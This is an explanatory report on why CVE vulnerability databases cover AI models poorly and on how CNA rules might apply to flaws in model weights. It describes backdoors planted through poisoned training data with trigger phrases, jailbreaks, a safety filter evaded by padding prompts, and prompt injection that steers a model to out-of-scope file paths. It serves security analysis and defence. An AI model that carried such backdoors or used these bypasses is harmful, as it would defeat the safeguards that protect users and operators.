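# Why CVE databases cover AI models poorly, and how scanning model weights could be made useful

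## What is a vulnerability record, and how does a scanner use it?

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalog of security flaws in software and hardware. Each entry, called a CVE record, describes one flaw and has a unique CVE ID, such as CVE-2017-9788. Organizations list the programs they run, look each one up in the catalog, and replace the versions that have known flaws. Many now also run trained AI models, but looking up a model usually returns nothing, which is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

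The first CVE IDs date from 1999. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, put that year's total at 1,500 and the total by August 2020 at about 140,000. By March 30, 2026 the catalog held 323,000 records, according to Alrich, in *Why is PURL so important for software security?*

### What a record contains and who writes it

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses, present in a particular product, that an attacker can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means the attacker can read something private, alter something protected, or stop the product from working.

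A weakness is the general kind of mistake behind a vulnerability. The standard list of weaknesses is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which includes the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Many CVE records can be examples of the same weakness. Spring and colleagues also distinguish a vulnerability from its instances, the individual machines that run the vulnerable product. Scanners find instances. For example, "buffer overflow" is a weakness, a buffer overflow in version 3.2 of some program is a vulnerability, and an office server running version 3.2 is an instance.

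Under the CVE Program's rules, a record must identify at least one product that the flaw affects or may affect, using details such as the supplier, the product name and the versions. It must also give the type or cause of the flaw (with a temporary exemption while the cause is unknown), a description in English, and at least one public reference other than the record itself. The rules recommend, but do not require, a CWE entry for the type of flaw and a list of fixed versions. A severity score is not required.

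CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) write these records. Many are suppliers, such as Microsoft or Red Hat, that cover their own products; others are research groups, national response teams or bug bounty firms. Each has a defined scope, and the CNA whose scope fits best, often the supplier, gets the first chance to assign an ID. CNAs have considerable discretion over what counts as a vulnerability. Spring and colleagues counted about 120 CNAs in 2020, and Alrich gives 498 for March 2026. A developer that is not a CNA can ask one with a suitable scope to write the record. If that fails, it can ask a CNA of last resort: Red Hat, MITRE (the nonprofit that administers the program) or CISA (the US cybersecurity agency).

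Other databases copy the records and add to them. The best known is the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST. NIST adds a severity score, CWE entries and machine-readable product names, a process called enrichment. Since April 15, 2026, it has prioritized only some records for enrichment. Spring and colleagues point out that when a US federal security rule tells agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean "in the NVD".

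### One lookup, step by step

Spring and colleagues illustrate the ordinary lookup with version 2.2.31 of the Apache HTTP Server, a widely used program that delivers web pages, and the flaw CVE-2017-9788. The flaw is in mod_auth_digest, a module that handles one method of logging in. A browser using this method sends a header made of key=value pairs. Between pairs, the module failed to clear the memory that held the value. If an attacker sent a first key with no equals sign, the server could crash or send back whatever an earlier request had left in that memory, possibly including someone else's confidential data.

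Apache wrote the record as the CNA for its own server. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, hosts a copy titled *CVE-2017-9788 (GCVE-0-2017-9788)* (2017). The NVD's additions appear in its own *CVE-2017-9788 Detail* and in GCVE's copy of the NVD's data, *FKIE_CVE-2017-9788* (2017).

| Field | Apache's record | NVD's additions |
|---|---|---|
| Product | "Apache HTTP Server", from the Apache Software Foundation | `cpe:2.3:a:apache:http_server` |
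| Affected versions | Text: "2.2.0 to 2.2.33" and "2.4.1 to 2.4.26" | Numeric ranges: up to 2.2.33, and 2.4.0 to 2.4.26 |
| Type of flaw | Free text: "Uninitialized memory reflection in mod_auth_digest" | CWE-200 (exposure of sensitive information) and CWE-20 (improper input validation) |
| Severity | None | 9.1 out of 10 |

The product name in the last column follows a scheme called CPE (Common Platform Enumeration), which gives a category (here "a", for application), a supplier and a product. A second scheme, purl (package URL), identifies a package by its ecosystem, name and version, written as `pkg:ecosystem/name@version`. Databases of flaws in open-source software already use purl widely, according to a commentary on Energy Central. The CVE Program has supported purls in its records since October 2025.

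The 9.1 comes from version 3.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates technical severity from 0 to 10. NIST's analysts judged that an attacker could exploit the flaw over the network with little difficulty, without an account or any action by a user, which gave 3.9 points for ease of exploitation. They rated the harm to confidentiality and availability as high and to integrity as none, which gave 5.2 points for impact and a total of 9.1. Under CVSS version 2.0, the same flaw scores 6.4, or "medium".

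Once the record is enriched, the scanner looks up vulnerabilities from an inventory of the organization's software. It can build one by connecting to each server on a network and reading the banner, a line of text that gives the server's name and version. This does not work for components inside a larger product, because they send no banner. For those, the organization needs a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a product's components.

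Suppose the inventory contains Apache HTTP Server 2.2.31. The scanner converts the name to its CPE form, finds the records that mention it and compares version numbers. Since 2.2.31 is below 2.2.33, it falls within the affected range, and the scanner reports CVE-2017-9788. The identifier leads to the supplier's notice, *CVE-2017-9788*, in which Rowe (2017) announced the flaw on July 13, 2017 and told all users to upgrade to 2.4.27, or at least to 2.2.34. Once the administrator installs either version, the next scan no longer finds a match.

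Rowe also suggested configuring the server to reject requests whose header had no equals sign in its first pair. Security staff would call this workaround a mitigation, because it reduces the danger but leaves the faulty code in place. A fix either removes that code or retires the system.

The scanner in this example does not test for the flaw. Tenable's *Apache 2.2.x < 2.2.34 Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2017), the page for a check in the commercial scanner Nessus, states that the check "relied only on the application's self-reported version number." An administrator who had applied Rowe's workaround would therefore get the same critical alert as one who had done nothing.

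Matching by version number can also produce errors. Tenable's check reports five CVEs for any Apache 2.2 server older than 2.2.34. According to Apache's list of vulnerabilities, one of them, CVE-2017-7668, was introduced by changes in 2.2.32, so the check reports it for version 2.2.31, which never had the bug. This error does little harm because the administrator has to upgrade anyway. But the scanner infers a match from the product's name and version number, so its result can be wrong whenever the recorded range of affected versions is wrong.

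### What the lookup depends on

The procedure works for Apache because of several facts about the product that are easy to take for granted.

One requirement is a stable product name. The scanner, the SBOM and the record must all refer to the product in the same way, or in ways that a program can translate. Names still vary somewhat, since Tenable's page lists two CPE names for the Apache HTTP server, `apache:http_server` and `apache:httpd`. Matching gets harder when a product is included in others. The NVD's entry for CVE-2017-9788 also covers Debian 8 and 9, macOS before 10.13.1 and a long list of Red Hat products. The CVE rules call for a single ID when several products share the vulnerable code, so somebody has to identify those products.

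Version numbers must also have an order. One release introduces a bug, a later one fixes it, and every release in between has it. For example, CVE-2026-119618 is a critical flaw in versions 2.4.55 through 2.4.70, which Apache fixed in version 2.4.71 on November 11, 2026. A server that has stayed at 2.4.27 since the 2017 upgrade is outside that range but inside the range of CVE-2026-63292, which runs from 2.4.0 through 2.4.68. A scanner can check both ranges with simple comparisons, but only because 27 comes before 55 and each number identifies a known state of the code.

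Somebody must then find the range of affected versions by tracing the flaw to particular lines of code and working out when they were added. The supplier usually does this, but may stop when it ends support for a version. Apache ended support for the 2.2 series in December 2017, and warns on its page for the series that later flaws may affect those versions but that it will not investigate or list them. The last flaw listed there, CVE-2017-9798, appears under the heading "Fixed in Apache HTTP Server 2.2.35-never". A lookup for a web server running 2.2.34 can therefore return few matches because nobody has checked whether later flaws affect it.

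CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should assign an ID whether or not a fix exists, so a record can describe a flaw that nobody has repaired. In that case, the scanner's lookup ends in a warning, and the owner has to find a mitigation or stop using the product.

The catalog also leaves out some security problems by design. Spring and colleagues give the example of an administrator setting the wrong file permissions on one machine. The product itself has no flaw, so the problem has no record and no lookup will find it. They conclude that CVE IDs drive the daily work of security teams more than vulnerabilities themselves do.

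### The parts of an AI system

Spring and colleagues divide machine learning into an algorithm, the mathematical procedure used for training; a model object, which training produces; and a system, which adds data processing, monitoring tools and sometimes sensors around the model. Dividing the system further helps with scanning.

A company might sort its incoming email with a model it downloaded from a public site. The *application* is the program that fetches each message, passes it to the model and files it according to the model's answer. The *framework* is a general-purpose library, such as TensorFlow or PyTorch, that carries out the model's arithmetic. The *loader*, often part of the framework, reads the model from disk into memory. All three are code written by programmers. They normally have names and version numbers, and they can have the same bugs as a web server. Spring and colleagues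 note that the existing system copes well with such flaws, and cite a buffer overflow in TensorFlow that has its own record, CVE-2018-10055.

The *weights* are data, often billions of numerical parameters set by training. The framework multiplies and adds them together with a numerical form of the email to compute the model's answer. The weights determine what the model does, although no programmer chose their individual values.

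The *model file* stores the weights, and whether it counts as code depends on its format. Some formats hold only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. Others can also hold instructions that the loader executes. The best-known example is pickle, a Python storage format long used for models, which can run code as soon as someone loads the file.

*Training data* is the collection of examples used to produce the weights, in this case perhaps a few million sorted emails. It usually stays with whoever trained the model, so the company may never see it. An attacker who can alter the examples can alter the weights. Attackers can also target other data around the model. Spring and colleagues describe an attacker who tampers with the benchmark data that a company uses to check its model, so that the model seems to be getting worse and the company wastes money retraining it.

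### Three meanings of "scanning a model"

With so many parts, "we scanned the model" can refer to quite different kinds of work.

Scanning can mean *looking up records*. The scanner searches for CVE records that match the names and versions of the model, the framework and the loader, as in the Apache example. It doesn't need to open the model file.

Scanning a model can mean *inspecting the file*. The scanner reads the file's contents without loading the model and looks for anything that would run when the file is opened, such as an instruction to start another program or connect to an outside server. This checks whether the file is safe to open, not how well the model sorts email.

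Scanning can also mean *testing the weights or the behavior*. The tester analyzes the weights directly, or runs the model on chosen inputs and studies the outputs. A typical target is a backdoor, which is behavior that someone has planted in the model and that appears only in response to a chosen trigger. For example, the email model might sort ordinary messages correctly but let through any message that contains a certain odd phrase. Analyzing the weights requires what Spring and colleagues call full access, a copy of the model that the tester can load and inspect. Running the model on chosen inputs requires only query access, the ability to send it inputs and see its outputs.

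A clean result from one of these scans does not rule out the problems the others look for. A file with no executable instructions can hold weights with a backdoor, and weights that sort email correctly can come in a file that installs malicious software when opened. If the company's loader is an old version with a published flaw, a lookup can find that flaw even when inspecting the model file and testing its weights reveal no problems.

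## How many CVE records concern AI, and what do they describe?

About 1.5% to 4.5% of recent CVE records concern AI, according to broad counts. Most of these describe ordinary programming mistakes in the software around a model, such as the application, framework or loader.

### About 2,000 records out of 128,000

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri et al., 2025) sorts about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 using a multi-agent system. The system follows an "actor-critic" pattern, in which one AI agent proposes an answer and another criticizes it.

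The system put each record into one of three categories. "Non-AI" covers records unrelated to AI. "AI Supply Chain" covers traditional flaws in the components used to build and run AI, such as the buffer overflow in TensorFlow mentioned earlier. "Adversarial AI" covers attacks on how a model learns or behaves, for example a message that tricks a chatbot into ignoring its instructions.

Roughly 2,000 of the records (about 1.57%) concerned AI. Around 1,340 of them (1.05% of all records) described supply-chain flaws, and around 670 (0.52%) involved adversarial AI. Records with adversarial implications became more common from 2024.

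These figures are sensitive to small classification errors because AI records are rare. If the system had wrongly flagged 1% of the other 126,000 records, it would have added about 1,260 false entries, more than half of the total it reported. It probably also missed some AI records, since many CVE descriptions are short and may not mention that a model is involved. Maugeri recommends that future studies also read the full advisories behind the records.

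The system then matched the adversarial records to NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which includes poisoning a model's training data and crafting inputs that fool it. Some categories had few records. Maugeri calls on researchers to cover these categories better and on people who write CVE records to include more detail.

### Flaws in the software around models

In *SoK*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed flaws in software for large language models (LLMs), the models that generate text in products such as ChatGPT. They selected 567 popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They gathered reports of flaws in these projects from the CVE catalog, GitHub's database of security advisories, several security companies and huntr, a site that pays people to find flaws in AI software.

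After the researchers removed duplicates, irrelevant reports and anything from before 2023, 597 vulnerabilities remained. They read these and kept the 529, in 75 projects, that concerned LLM software and had enough detail to analyze. Two of the researchers labeled a trial batch separately, and their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.91 after they clarified their guidelines.

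Half of the flaws (266) were in applications, including 210 in user interfaces and other front-end programs. Another 226 were in what Wang and colleagues call the model layer, and the remaining 37 were in software that stores or processes data. The model layer consists of software for training, monitoring and serving models, not the model weights. Tools for logging and managing models accounted for 124 of the flaws in this layer, and training frameworks for 67.

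Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, carried out a similar study of newer flaws. They searched GitHub's advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain", and found 295. The same weaknesses were common in both studies:

| Weakness | What an attacker can do | Wang and colleagues (529 flaws) | Shifat and colleagues (295 advisories) |
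|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | Reach files outside the permitted folder | 130 | 18 |
| Cross-site scripting | Run a script in another user's browser | 33 | 19 |
| Code injection | Make the program run the attacker's code | 29 | 24 |
| Unsafe deserialization | Run code hidden in stored data, such as a pickle file | 27 | 22 |
| Operating system command injection | Run commands on the underlying computer | 26 | 19 |

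(The 130 path traversal flaws cover five related CWE entries, and the 18 cover only the main one, CWE-22.)

All of these weaknesses also occur in software unrelated to AI. For example, CVE-2023-48299 is a path traversal flaw in TorchServe, a program that runs models on a server. TorchServe unpacked models from archive files, and an attacker could choose the paths of the files inside an archive so that TorchServe wrote them outside the intended folder. The flaw was in the code that unpacked the archive, and it would have been the same if the archive had held something other than a model.

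Another record, CVE-2024-3568, describes unsafe deserialization in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running and training models. If a user loaded a malicious checkpoint (a saved copy of a model), the library could run code hidden in a pickle file. The record names the library, so someone with an old version can find it by looking up Transformers, but looking up the name of a malicious model would not find it.

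Some records do involve a model's behavior. Wang and colleagues placed 28 flaws under CWE-1426, which covers software that fails to check a generative model's output before using it. In CVE-2023-39662, the library llama_index asked a model to write Python code and then ran whatever code it returned. An attacker who could influence the model's input could run commands on the server. Here too, the record is for the library, whose developers could fix the flaw without retraining the model.

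Shifat and colleagues, by contrast, found no new type of weakness specific to LLMs. The disagreement may be partly about labels, because the llama_index flaw also fits the older category of code injection. To see what the CWE labels leave out, they reclassified 100 of the advisories using a list of LLM risks from OWASP, a software security nonprofit. The largest category was supply-chain risk, at 44%. They assigned 20% to "excessive agency", meaning a model has too much freedom to act, and 18% to prompt injection, in which crafted text manipulates a model. Some advisories (37%) fell into more than one category.

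GitHub's advisories have no field to show that a flaw involves an LLM, so Shifat and colleagues had to identify such flaws from the descriptions and each package's documentation. Anyone who wants to filter the records for those that concern a model's behavior has the same problem.

Both studies started from software projects or advisories about software packages, so they were unlikely to find a flaw recorded against weights alone. Maugeri searched more widely, so the 670 adversarial records in that study are a better place to look for flaws in models themselves, although many may name the software that uses the model, as the llama_index record does.

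### Problems that developers report without a CVE ID

Developers also discuss security problems in public without requesting a CVE ID. Nguyen, Le and Babar collected such discussions from GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, for *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026). They started with 687,653 active models on Hugging Face, followed links from their pages to related code on GitHub, and gathered 2.2 million discussions from the two sites.

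Only about 1% of the posts contained a word such as "vulnerability", "security" or "CVE". To find security discussions that lacked such words, the researchers labeled 723 posts by hand and used them to train distilBERT, a small language model, to recognize these discussions. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1, was 0.89 on a separate set of 100 posts. Only 18 of those posts concerned security, so the score is fairly uncertain.

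Nguyen and colleagues identified 312,868 security discussions, about 14% of the total, including the posts they had confirmed by hand. They could link only 320 of these, about one in a thousand, to a CVE ID.

This does not mean that 99.9% of AI flaws go unrecorded, because many posts can discuss the same flaw, and a post written before anyone requests an ID will not mention one. Nguyen and colleagues also define security broadly enough to include accidents that make a system unavailable. They read a sample of 869 posts and discarded 116 (13.3%) as unrelated to security. About a third of the remaining 753 described software incompatibilities that few security teams would expect to find in a CVE record, such as a program that crashed because it did not recognize a file type.

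The sample is more useful for showing what kinds of problems developers run into. The researchers gave each post one or more labels, for both the problem and any solution that people proposed:

| Where the problem or solution was | Problem labels | Solution labels |
|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 |
| External tools and services | 339 | 289 |
| Model | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

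Problems with models and data made up 16% of the problem labels, and developers had few solutions for them. Some came close to being flaws in the weights. For example, users reported that a version of Mistral 7B kept generating empty output until the service crashed. Another model began inserting unrequested web links, some of which could lead to phishing sites, after its developers trained it further on a badly prepared dataset. Other posts described models that revealed traces of their training data or wrote malicious code when a user phrased the request in a certain way.

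Most of the proposed solutions were workarounds, such as rewording the prompt or filtering the output. An ordinary CVE record can point to a fixed version, but for many of these problems nobody had offered one.

A scanner may still miss a flaw that has a CVE ID. In *Poster*, a preliminary study presented at a security conference, Ayala and Garcia (2025) analyzed 6,427 huntr reports on AI and other software. Of the AI flaws with CVE IDs, 44.4% were missing from the NVD, so a scanner that relied only on the NVD would have missed them. Ayala and Garcia attribute this gap partly to NIST's backlog in 2024.

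They also found that 49.5% of the AI flaws with a severity rating remained unfixed, compared with 0.3% of flaws in other software. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the AI reports date from September 2023 onward, and developers had more time to fix the flaws in the older reports on other software.

### Why the counts range from four to thousands

Security companies have published their own counts, which differ enormously. Fluency Security searched the NVD for flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations, excluding secondary tools, and found four for 2024, all involving prompt injection. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, counted 1,583 for the same year.

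Girnus and colleagues of the security company Trend Micro filtered the whole catalog by keyword and had a language model check the matches. They found 6,086 AI records from 2018 to 2025, including 2,130 in 2025, or 4.42% of that year's total. Just over half, 3,127, concerned graphics processors and other hardware, including Nvidia's drivers. Graphics processors run most large AI models, but they also run video games. Without the hardware records, 2,959 remain, or about 1.3% of all CVEs from those years. That is close to Maugeri's 1.57%, although the two periods differ.

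A company can also count AI CVEs by starting from a list of vendors. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story headlines are scarier than reality* counted more than 1,250 CVEs across 50 AI vendors. This approach finds flaws whose descriptions never mention AI, but it misses flaws from any vendor not on the list.

| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency Security | NVD entries for AI frameworks and their implementations | 2024 | 4 |
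| Shifat and colleagues | GitHub advisories containing LLM-related keywords | January 2025 to January 2026 | 295 |
| Wang and colleagues | Flaws in popular LLM projects, checked by hand | January 2023 to October 2024 | 529 |
| Expel | CVEs from 50 AI vendors | All those tracked at publication | Over 1,250 |
| Maugeri | CVE records classified by AI agents | 2021 to 2025 | About 2,000 |
| Girnus and colleagues | CVE records filtered by keyword and checked by a language model | 2018 to 2025 | 6,086 |

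Keyword searches also pick up irrelevant results. Shifat and colleagues checked every package in their 295 advisories and found that 35 advisories (12%) affected software unrelated to LLMs. Another 34 affected general-purpose packages that people often use with LLMs, and whether to count those depends on how an LLM-related advisory is defined.

Girnus and colleagues forecast 2,800 to 3,600 AI records for 2026, 31% to 69% more than in 2025. The forecast uses the same broad definition, so hardware would again make up a large part of the total.

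### What could explain so few records

The number of published records depends on how many flaws AI systems have, how many people look for them, whether people who find flaws have somewhere to report them, and whether the flaws qualify for a CVE ID. A low count could result from any of these factors.

For the software around models, there is good evidence that the number of recorded vulnerabilities depends partly on how hard people look for them. Of the 597 vulnerabilities that Wang and colleagues read, 397 had appeared on huntr, which pays people for finding vulnerabilities. Girnus and colleagues' yearly count rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, largely because Google audited TensorFlow. A project with no CVE records may have few flaws, or it may never have had such an audit.

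Popular models also get more attention. Nguyen and colleagues found an average of 2.55 security reports per base model on Hugging Face and 1.69 per derived model, meaning one made from another model, for instance by further training. Derived models may have fewer reports because fewer people use them.

The lack of a reporting channel is an obstacle to creating CVE records, though nobody has measured how many records it prevents. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36%, or about 95, provided no channel for reporting a vulnerability. Only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks, so someone who finds a problem with a model's behavior often cannot tell whether the vendor wants to hear about it. They can still report it to a CNA of last resort, but that takes more effort and some knowledge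 of the CVE system.

Some evidence also suggests that reviewers reject AI reports. Ayala and Garcia found that AI reports on huntr were marked "Informative" or "Not Applicable" more often than reports on other software. This may be because reviewers were stricter with AI reports or because the reports were worse. Whether a flaw in a model's weights gets a CVE record also depends on whether the CVE rules allow one.

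None of these studies can distinguish between the four explanations for weights. The posts that Nguyen and colleagues read are evidence that models have security problems, but they do not show how common those problems are. To find that out, researchers would have to test a known number of models with the same method, report every flaw they found, and keep track of which reports CNAs refused, because refused requests leave no record in the catalog.

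## Can a flaw in a trained model receive a CVE identifier?

Some flaws in trained models can receive a CVE identifier. The CVE Program's rules do not exclude trained models, and they allow CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to assign an ID when someone has tampered with a product. For most problems with a model's behavior, the CNA decides whether to assign one. The CNA is often the company that made the model, and some of these companies, such as OpenAI, do not assign IDs for model behavior.

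### What the rules require

Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's rules took effect on August 25, 2026. In these rules, MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation, and MAY marks a choice for the CNA.

A CNA first decides whether the reported problem is a vulnerability. The definition given earlier, which concerns harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, also covers "conditions or behaviors" that allow someone to violate an "explicit or implicit security policy".

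The rules are unclear about whether the second part widens the definition or only restates it. Rule 4.1.2 supports the wider reading, since its examples of a security impact include "another violation of security policy". This matters for models because a developer may forbid outputs that expose no private data and damage no system, such as instructions for making a weapon. A CNA would have to decide whether such a ban is a security policy.

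Several other rules affect whether a flaw in a model gets an ID, and how many IDs it gets:

| Rule | Subject | What it tells CNAs |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.6 | Bypassing a defense | SHOULD NOT treat the ability to bypass inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation as a vulnerability, unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability |
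| 4.1.7 | Malicious code | MUST NOT treat general-purpose, deliberately malicious code as a vulnerability |
| 4.1.8 | Tampered products | MAY treat a product that someone has modified to be malicious as a vulnerability; examples include trojan horses and backdoors |
| 4.1.9 | Separate flaws | SHOULD consider whether developers can fix each flaw independently |
| 4.2.3 | Type of technology | MUST NOT decide on assignment solely because of the type of technology |
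| 4.2.13 | Shared code | MUST NOT assign more than one ID when products share the vulnerable code; SHOULD assign different IDs when they do not, or when the CNA is uncertain |
| 4.2.14 | Use of another product's functionality or specification | MUST assign an ID to each known vulnerable implementation if a secure way of using it exists; MUST assign a single ID if none exists; SHOULD assign different IDs if uncertain |
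| 4.4.3 | Doubtful cases | SHOULD assign an ID if a reasonable effort in good faith produces no clear decision |

Rule 4.2.3 gives artificial intelligence and machine learning as examples of a type of technology. A CNA therefore cannot refuse an ID merely because the flaw is in a model, but it can refuse because the flaw has no security impact.

Rule 4.2.14 explains why llama_index, the library that ran whatever Python code a model returned, got its own ID. A program can use a model's output securely by not running it as code. Any other library with the same flaw would need a separate ID, even if it used the same model.

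### NVIDIA's argument against IDs for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVE IDs should normally go to the software that loads and uses a model's weights, because the weights are a static file that does nothing by itself. The code around them manages users' sessions, handles data and controls access, so developers make exploitable mistakes there.

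The article compares a model under attack to the database in a blind SQL injection attack. In that attack, a website inserts a visitor's text into a database query without checking it. The visitor can then extract confidential data one bit at a time by sending a series of crafted queries. The database works as designed, and the flaw is in the website. NVIDIA argues that a model that receives a hostile input is likewise only performing inference (computing an output from an input), and that the application should have controlled access or detected the attack.

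NVIDIA proposes two questions for deciding whether a model should get an ID:

1. Has the model failed to compute outputs as intended, and does that failure breach security?
2. Does the problem belong to this model alone, so that an ID would help users find and fix it?

For almost all attacks, NVIDIA answers no to both. Anyone with unrestricted access to a model can try to copy it, extract its training data or fool it with crafted inputs. Giving one model a CVE ID would add no information, because models in general are open to these attacks.

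The exception is deliberate poisoning of the training data, which can plant a backdoor that others can reproduce and that exists only in particular weights. NVIDIA accepts that such a model may warrant a CVE ID, but considers checks on the origin and authenticity of data a better answer to many of these incidents.

### Seven cases

The table applies the rules to seven kinds of problem. The middle column gives interpretations, since the CVE Program has not published rulings on these cases.

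| Problem | Likely result under the CVE rules | NVIDIA's position |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bug in a framework | SHOULD get an ID, which names the framework | ID for the framework |
| Malicious file uploaded as a model | MUST NOT get an ID as malicious code (4.1.7); the loader may have a separate flaw | Any ID belongs to the framework |
| Genuine model replaced by a tampered copy | MAY get an ID (4.1.8) | Supply-chain problem, better tracked in other ways |
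| Backdoor from poisoned training data | MAY get an ID (4.1.8), if poisoning counts as tampering | Possible exception |
| Jailbreak | SHOULD NOT get an ID if the model's refusals count as an imperfect defense (4.1.6) | No ID for the model |
| Adversarial input | Depends on what the model is for (4.1.2 and 4.1.6) | No ID for the model |
| Memorized training data | Could get an ID if the data is confidential | No ID for the model |

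**Malicious files and tampered copies.** An attacker might upload a file labeled as a language model that steals passwords when someone opens it. The file is malware, which the catalog does not list. If the loader was supposed to open files safely but ran the hidden code, the loader has a vulnerability that can get an ID.

If the attacker instead breaks into a developer's account and replaces a real model with a tampered copy, a CNA MAY assign an ID, because someone has modified a legitimate product. The record could name the developer's model and the dates when the tampered copy was online, since the rules accept dates as well as version numbers. People who downloaded the model on those dates would know to replace it.

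In some cases, the rules do not make clear which of the two provisions applies. For example, an attacker might copy a well-known model, add malicious code and upload the result from an account with a similar name. The copy is a modified product, but the developer's model has not changed.

When an attacker plants a backdoor by poisoning the training data, the developer unknowingly trains it into the model, and nobody tampers with the finished model. Rule 4.1.8 covers "similar supply chain compromises" as well as modified products, and training data is part of a model's supply chain, so the backdoor could qualify even if a strict CNA concluded that no one "modified" the product.

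The CNA could also rely on the general definition of a vulnerability. If a secret phrase gets any message past an email filter, an attacker can exploit the filter to violate a security policy. The CNA would need reasonable evidence, and a trigger phrase it can test is stronger evidence than a suspicious pattern in the weights. If the supplier agrees that the backdoor is a vulnerability, other CNAs SHOULD accept that.

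Under rule 4.2.18, however, CNAs MUST NOT assign IDs for vulnerabilities that someone deliberately implemented for education or research. Researchers who study backdoor detection may publish models they backdoored on purpose, and a company that downloaded one by mistake would find no CVE record of the backdoor.

It is also unclear how many IDs a backdoor that spreads to derived models would need. Suppose 200 people download a model with a backdoor, train it further and publish the results. If the weights count as shared code, all 201 models MUST share one ID. But weights are not code in the usual sense, and further training changes them. A CNA that is uncertain whether the models share vulnerable code SHOULD assign different IDs, which could mean 201 records. Under Rule 4.2.12, however, a CNA that is uncertain whether two problems are independently fixable SHOULD assign only one ID.

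Ordinary software has a similar problem with forks, which are separate versions that other developers make from a project's code. The CVE Program's June *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) describe a fork with vulnerabilities that attackers were exploiting. These vulnerabilities had no CVE records because the CNA for the original project did not recognize forks. A CVE working group was leaning toward treating the fork as a distinct product with its own ID.

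A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Rule 4.1.6 fits jailbreaks fairly well if refusal training counts as "exploit mitigation", since no developer expects that training to work every time. The CVE Program revised the rule in version 4.2.0 to clarify it, but the text does not mention jailbreaks.

The rule has exceptions that could apply to parts of a model's defenses. For example, a separate filter might check only the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, so anyone could get past it by starting with a long story. This would be a specific vulnerability in the filter, and the developer could fix it without retraining the model. A CNA could also assign an ID if a defense is "fundamentally ineffective", but the rules don't set a failure rate for meeting that standard.

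Crafted text can do more harm when the model controls other software. CVE-2026-34451 is a flaw in the Claude SDK for TypeScript, Anthropic's toolkit for building applications on its Claude models. According to CVELogic's copy of the record, the toolkit let a model read and write files in one folder, but its check on file paths was too loose. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the model supply a path to a neighboring folder whose name began the same way. The model's susceptibility to prompt injection was part of the attack, but the record describes the faulty check. It covers versions from 0.79.0 up to, but not including, 0.81.0, so an ordinary scanner can match it to an installed copy of the toolkit.

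**Adversarial inputs.** These are inputs that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong answer. NVIDIA's example is a stop sign that a vision model mistakes for a speed limit sign after changes too small for people to notice. Under the CVE rules, the result depends on the model's job:

- If a photo app labels a cat as a dog, there is no security impact, so a CNA SHOULD NOT treat the error as a vulnerability.
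- If an attacker alters a virus until an AI virus scanner misses it, the attacker has bypassed an imperfect detector, so again a CNA SHOULD NOT.
- If a printed pattern lets a stranger through a face-recognition login, the attacker has gained access, which the rules list as a security impact. A CNA could reasonably assign an ID.

An attacker could make millions of patterns that fool the same login system. The patterns would probably not need millions of CVE IDs, because retraining the model would normally stop many of them at once. If some still worked after retraining, the CNA is allowed to treat what remains as a new vulnerability or keep using the old ID.

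Models sometimes reproduce memorized text from their training data. If a crafted prompt makes a model reveal a patient's medical record, this clearly harms confidentiality. A CNA could find that this meets the definition, and it SHOULD assign an ID if it cannot decide. The argument is weaker if the model repeats text that anyone can find on the web.

In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular record was in a model's training set, without seeing the data itself. If the model was trained on one clinic's patients, this could reveal that someone was treated there. Under the rules, however, a CNA SHOULD NOT assign an ID to a product that was never publicly available, which would include a model the clinic has never made public.

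### Where the rules are broader than NVIDIA's test

The rules support NVIDIA's position on malicious files and on applications that use a model's output carelessly, and they partly support its position on jailbreaks. But NVIDIA's test adds conditions that are not in the rules.

A model does not have to fail at its intended function to have a vulnerability, because the CVE rules allow for vulnerabilities in products that work as designed. For example, CNAs SHOULD count insecure default settings, even though the program is following those settings correctly. Rule 4.1.13 also cites CVE-2004-2761 as an example of a cryptographic algorithm that became insecure as computers grew more powerful, although it still did what its designers had specified.

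NVIDIA also describes CVEs as a way to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses". The rules treat flaws as separate if they can be fixed independently, but CNAs SHOULD assign an ID whether or not a fix is available. A flaw could therefore get an ID even if nobody knows how to train it out of the model.

The demand that a problem be unique to one model is harder to assess. Every buffer overflow also belongs to a known class of flaw, and CVE records are useful because they identify the affected products and versions. A CVE record stating that a particular model reveals a particular set of medical records would be similarly specific. If a problem affects every use of some shared functionality, rule 4.2.14 requires a single ID.

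Still, NVIDIA has a good practical point about general susceptibility. If every version of every model is open to some jailbreak, recording this for one model does not help anyone choose a safer version. CWE is a better place for such general problems, and Cisco reports that a working group of industry and government experts has begun adding AI-related entries to it. In 2020, Spring and colleagues considered what would happen if models received CVE IDs for these general problems anyway.

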